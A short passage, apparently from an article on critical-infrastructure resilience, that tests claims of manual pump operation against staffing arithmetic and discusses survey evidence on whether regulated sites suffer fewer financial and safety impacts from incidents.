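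Manual operation is another common promise that needs evidence. The coalition cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain it beyond 48 hours. If staff had to visit each of 50 pumps three times a day, and one person could make ten visits in a shift, the utility would need to fill 15 shifts a day. A written procedure for running the pumps by hand is weak evidence unless the utility has enough trained people to cover those shifts.

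It is hard to measure whether this documentation reduces harm. The SANS Institute, a security training company, found in a survey that regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but almost 50% fewer financial and safety impacts. Regulated sites may also be larger and better staffed, so the rules may not account for the whole difference.
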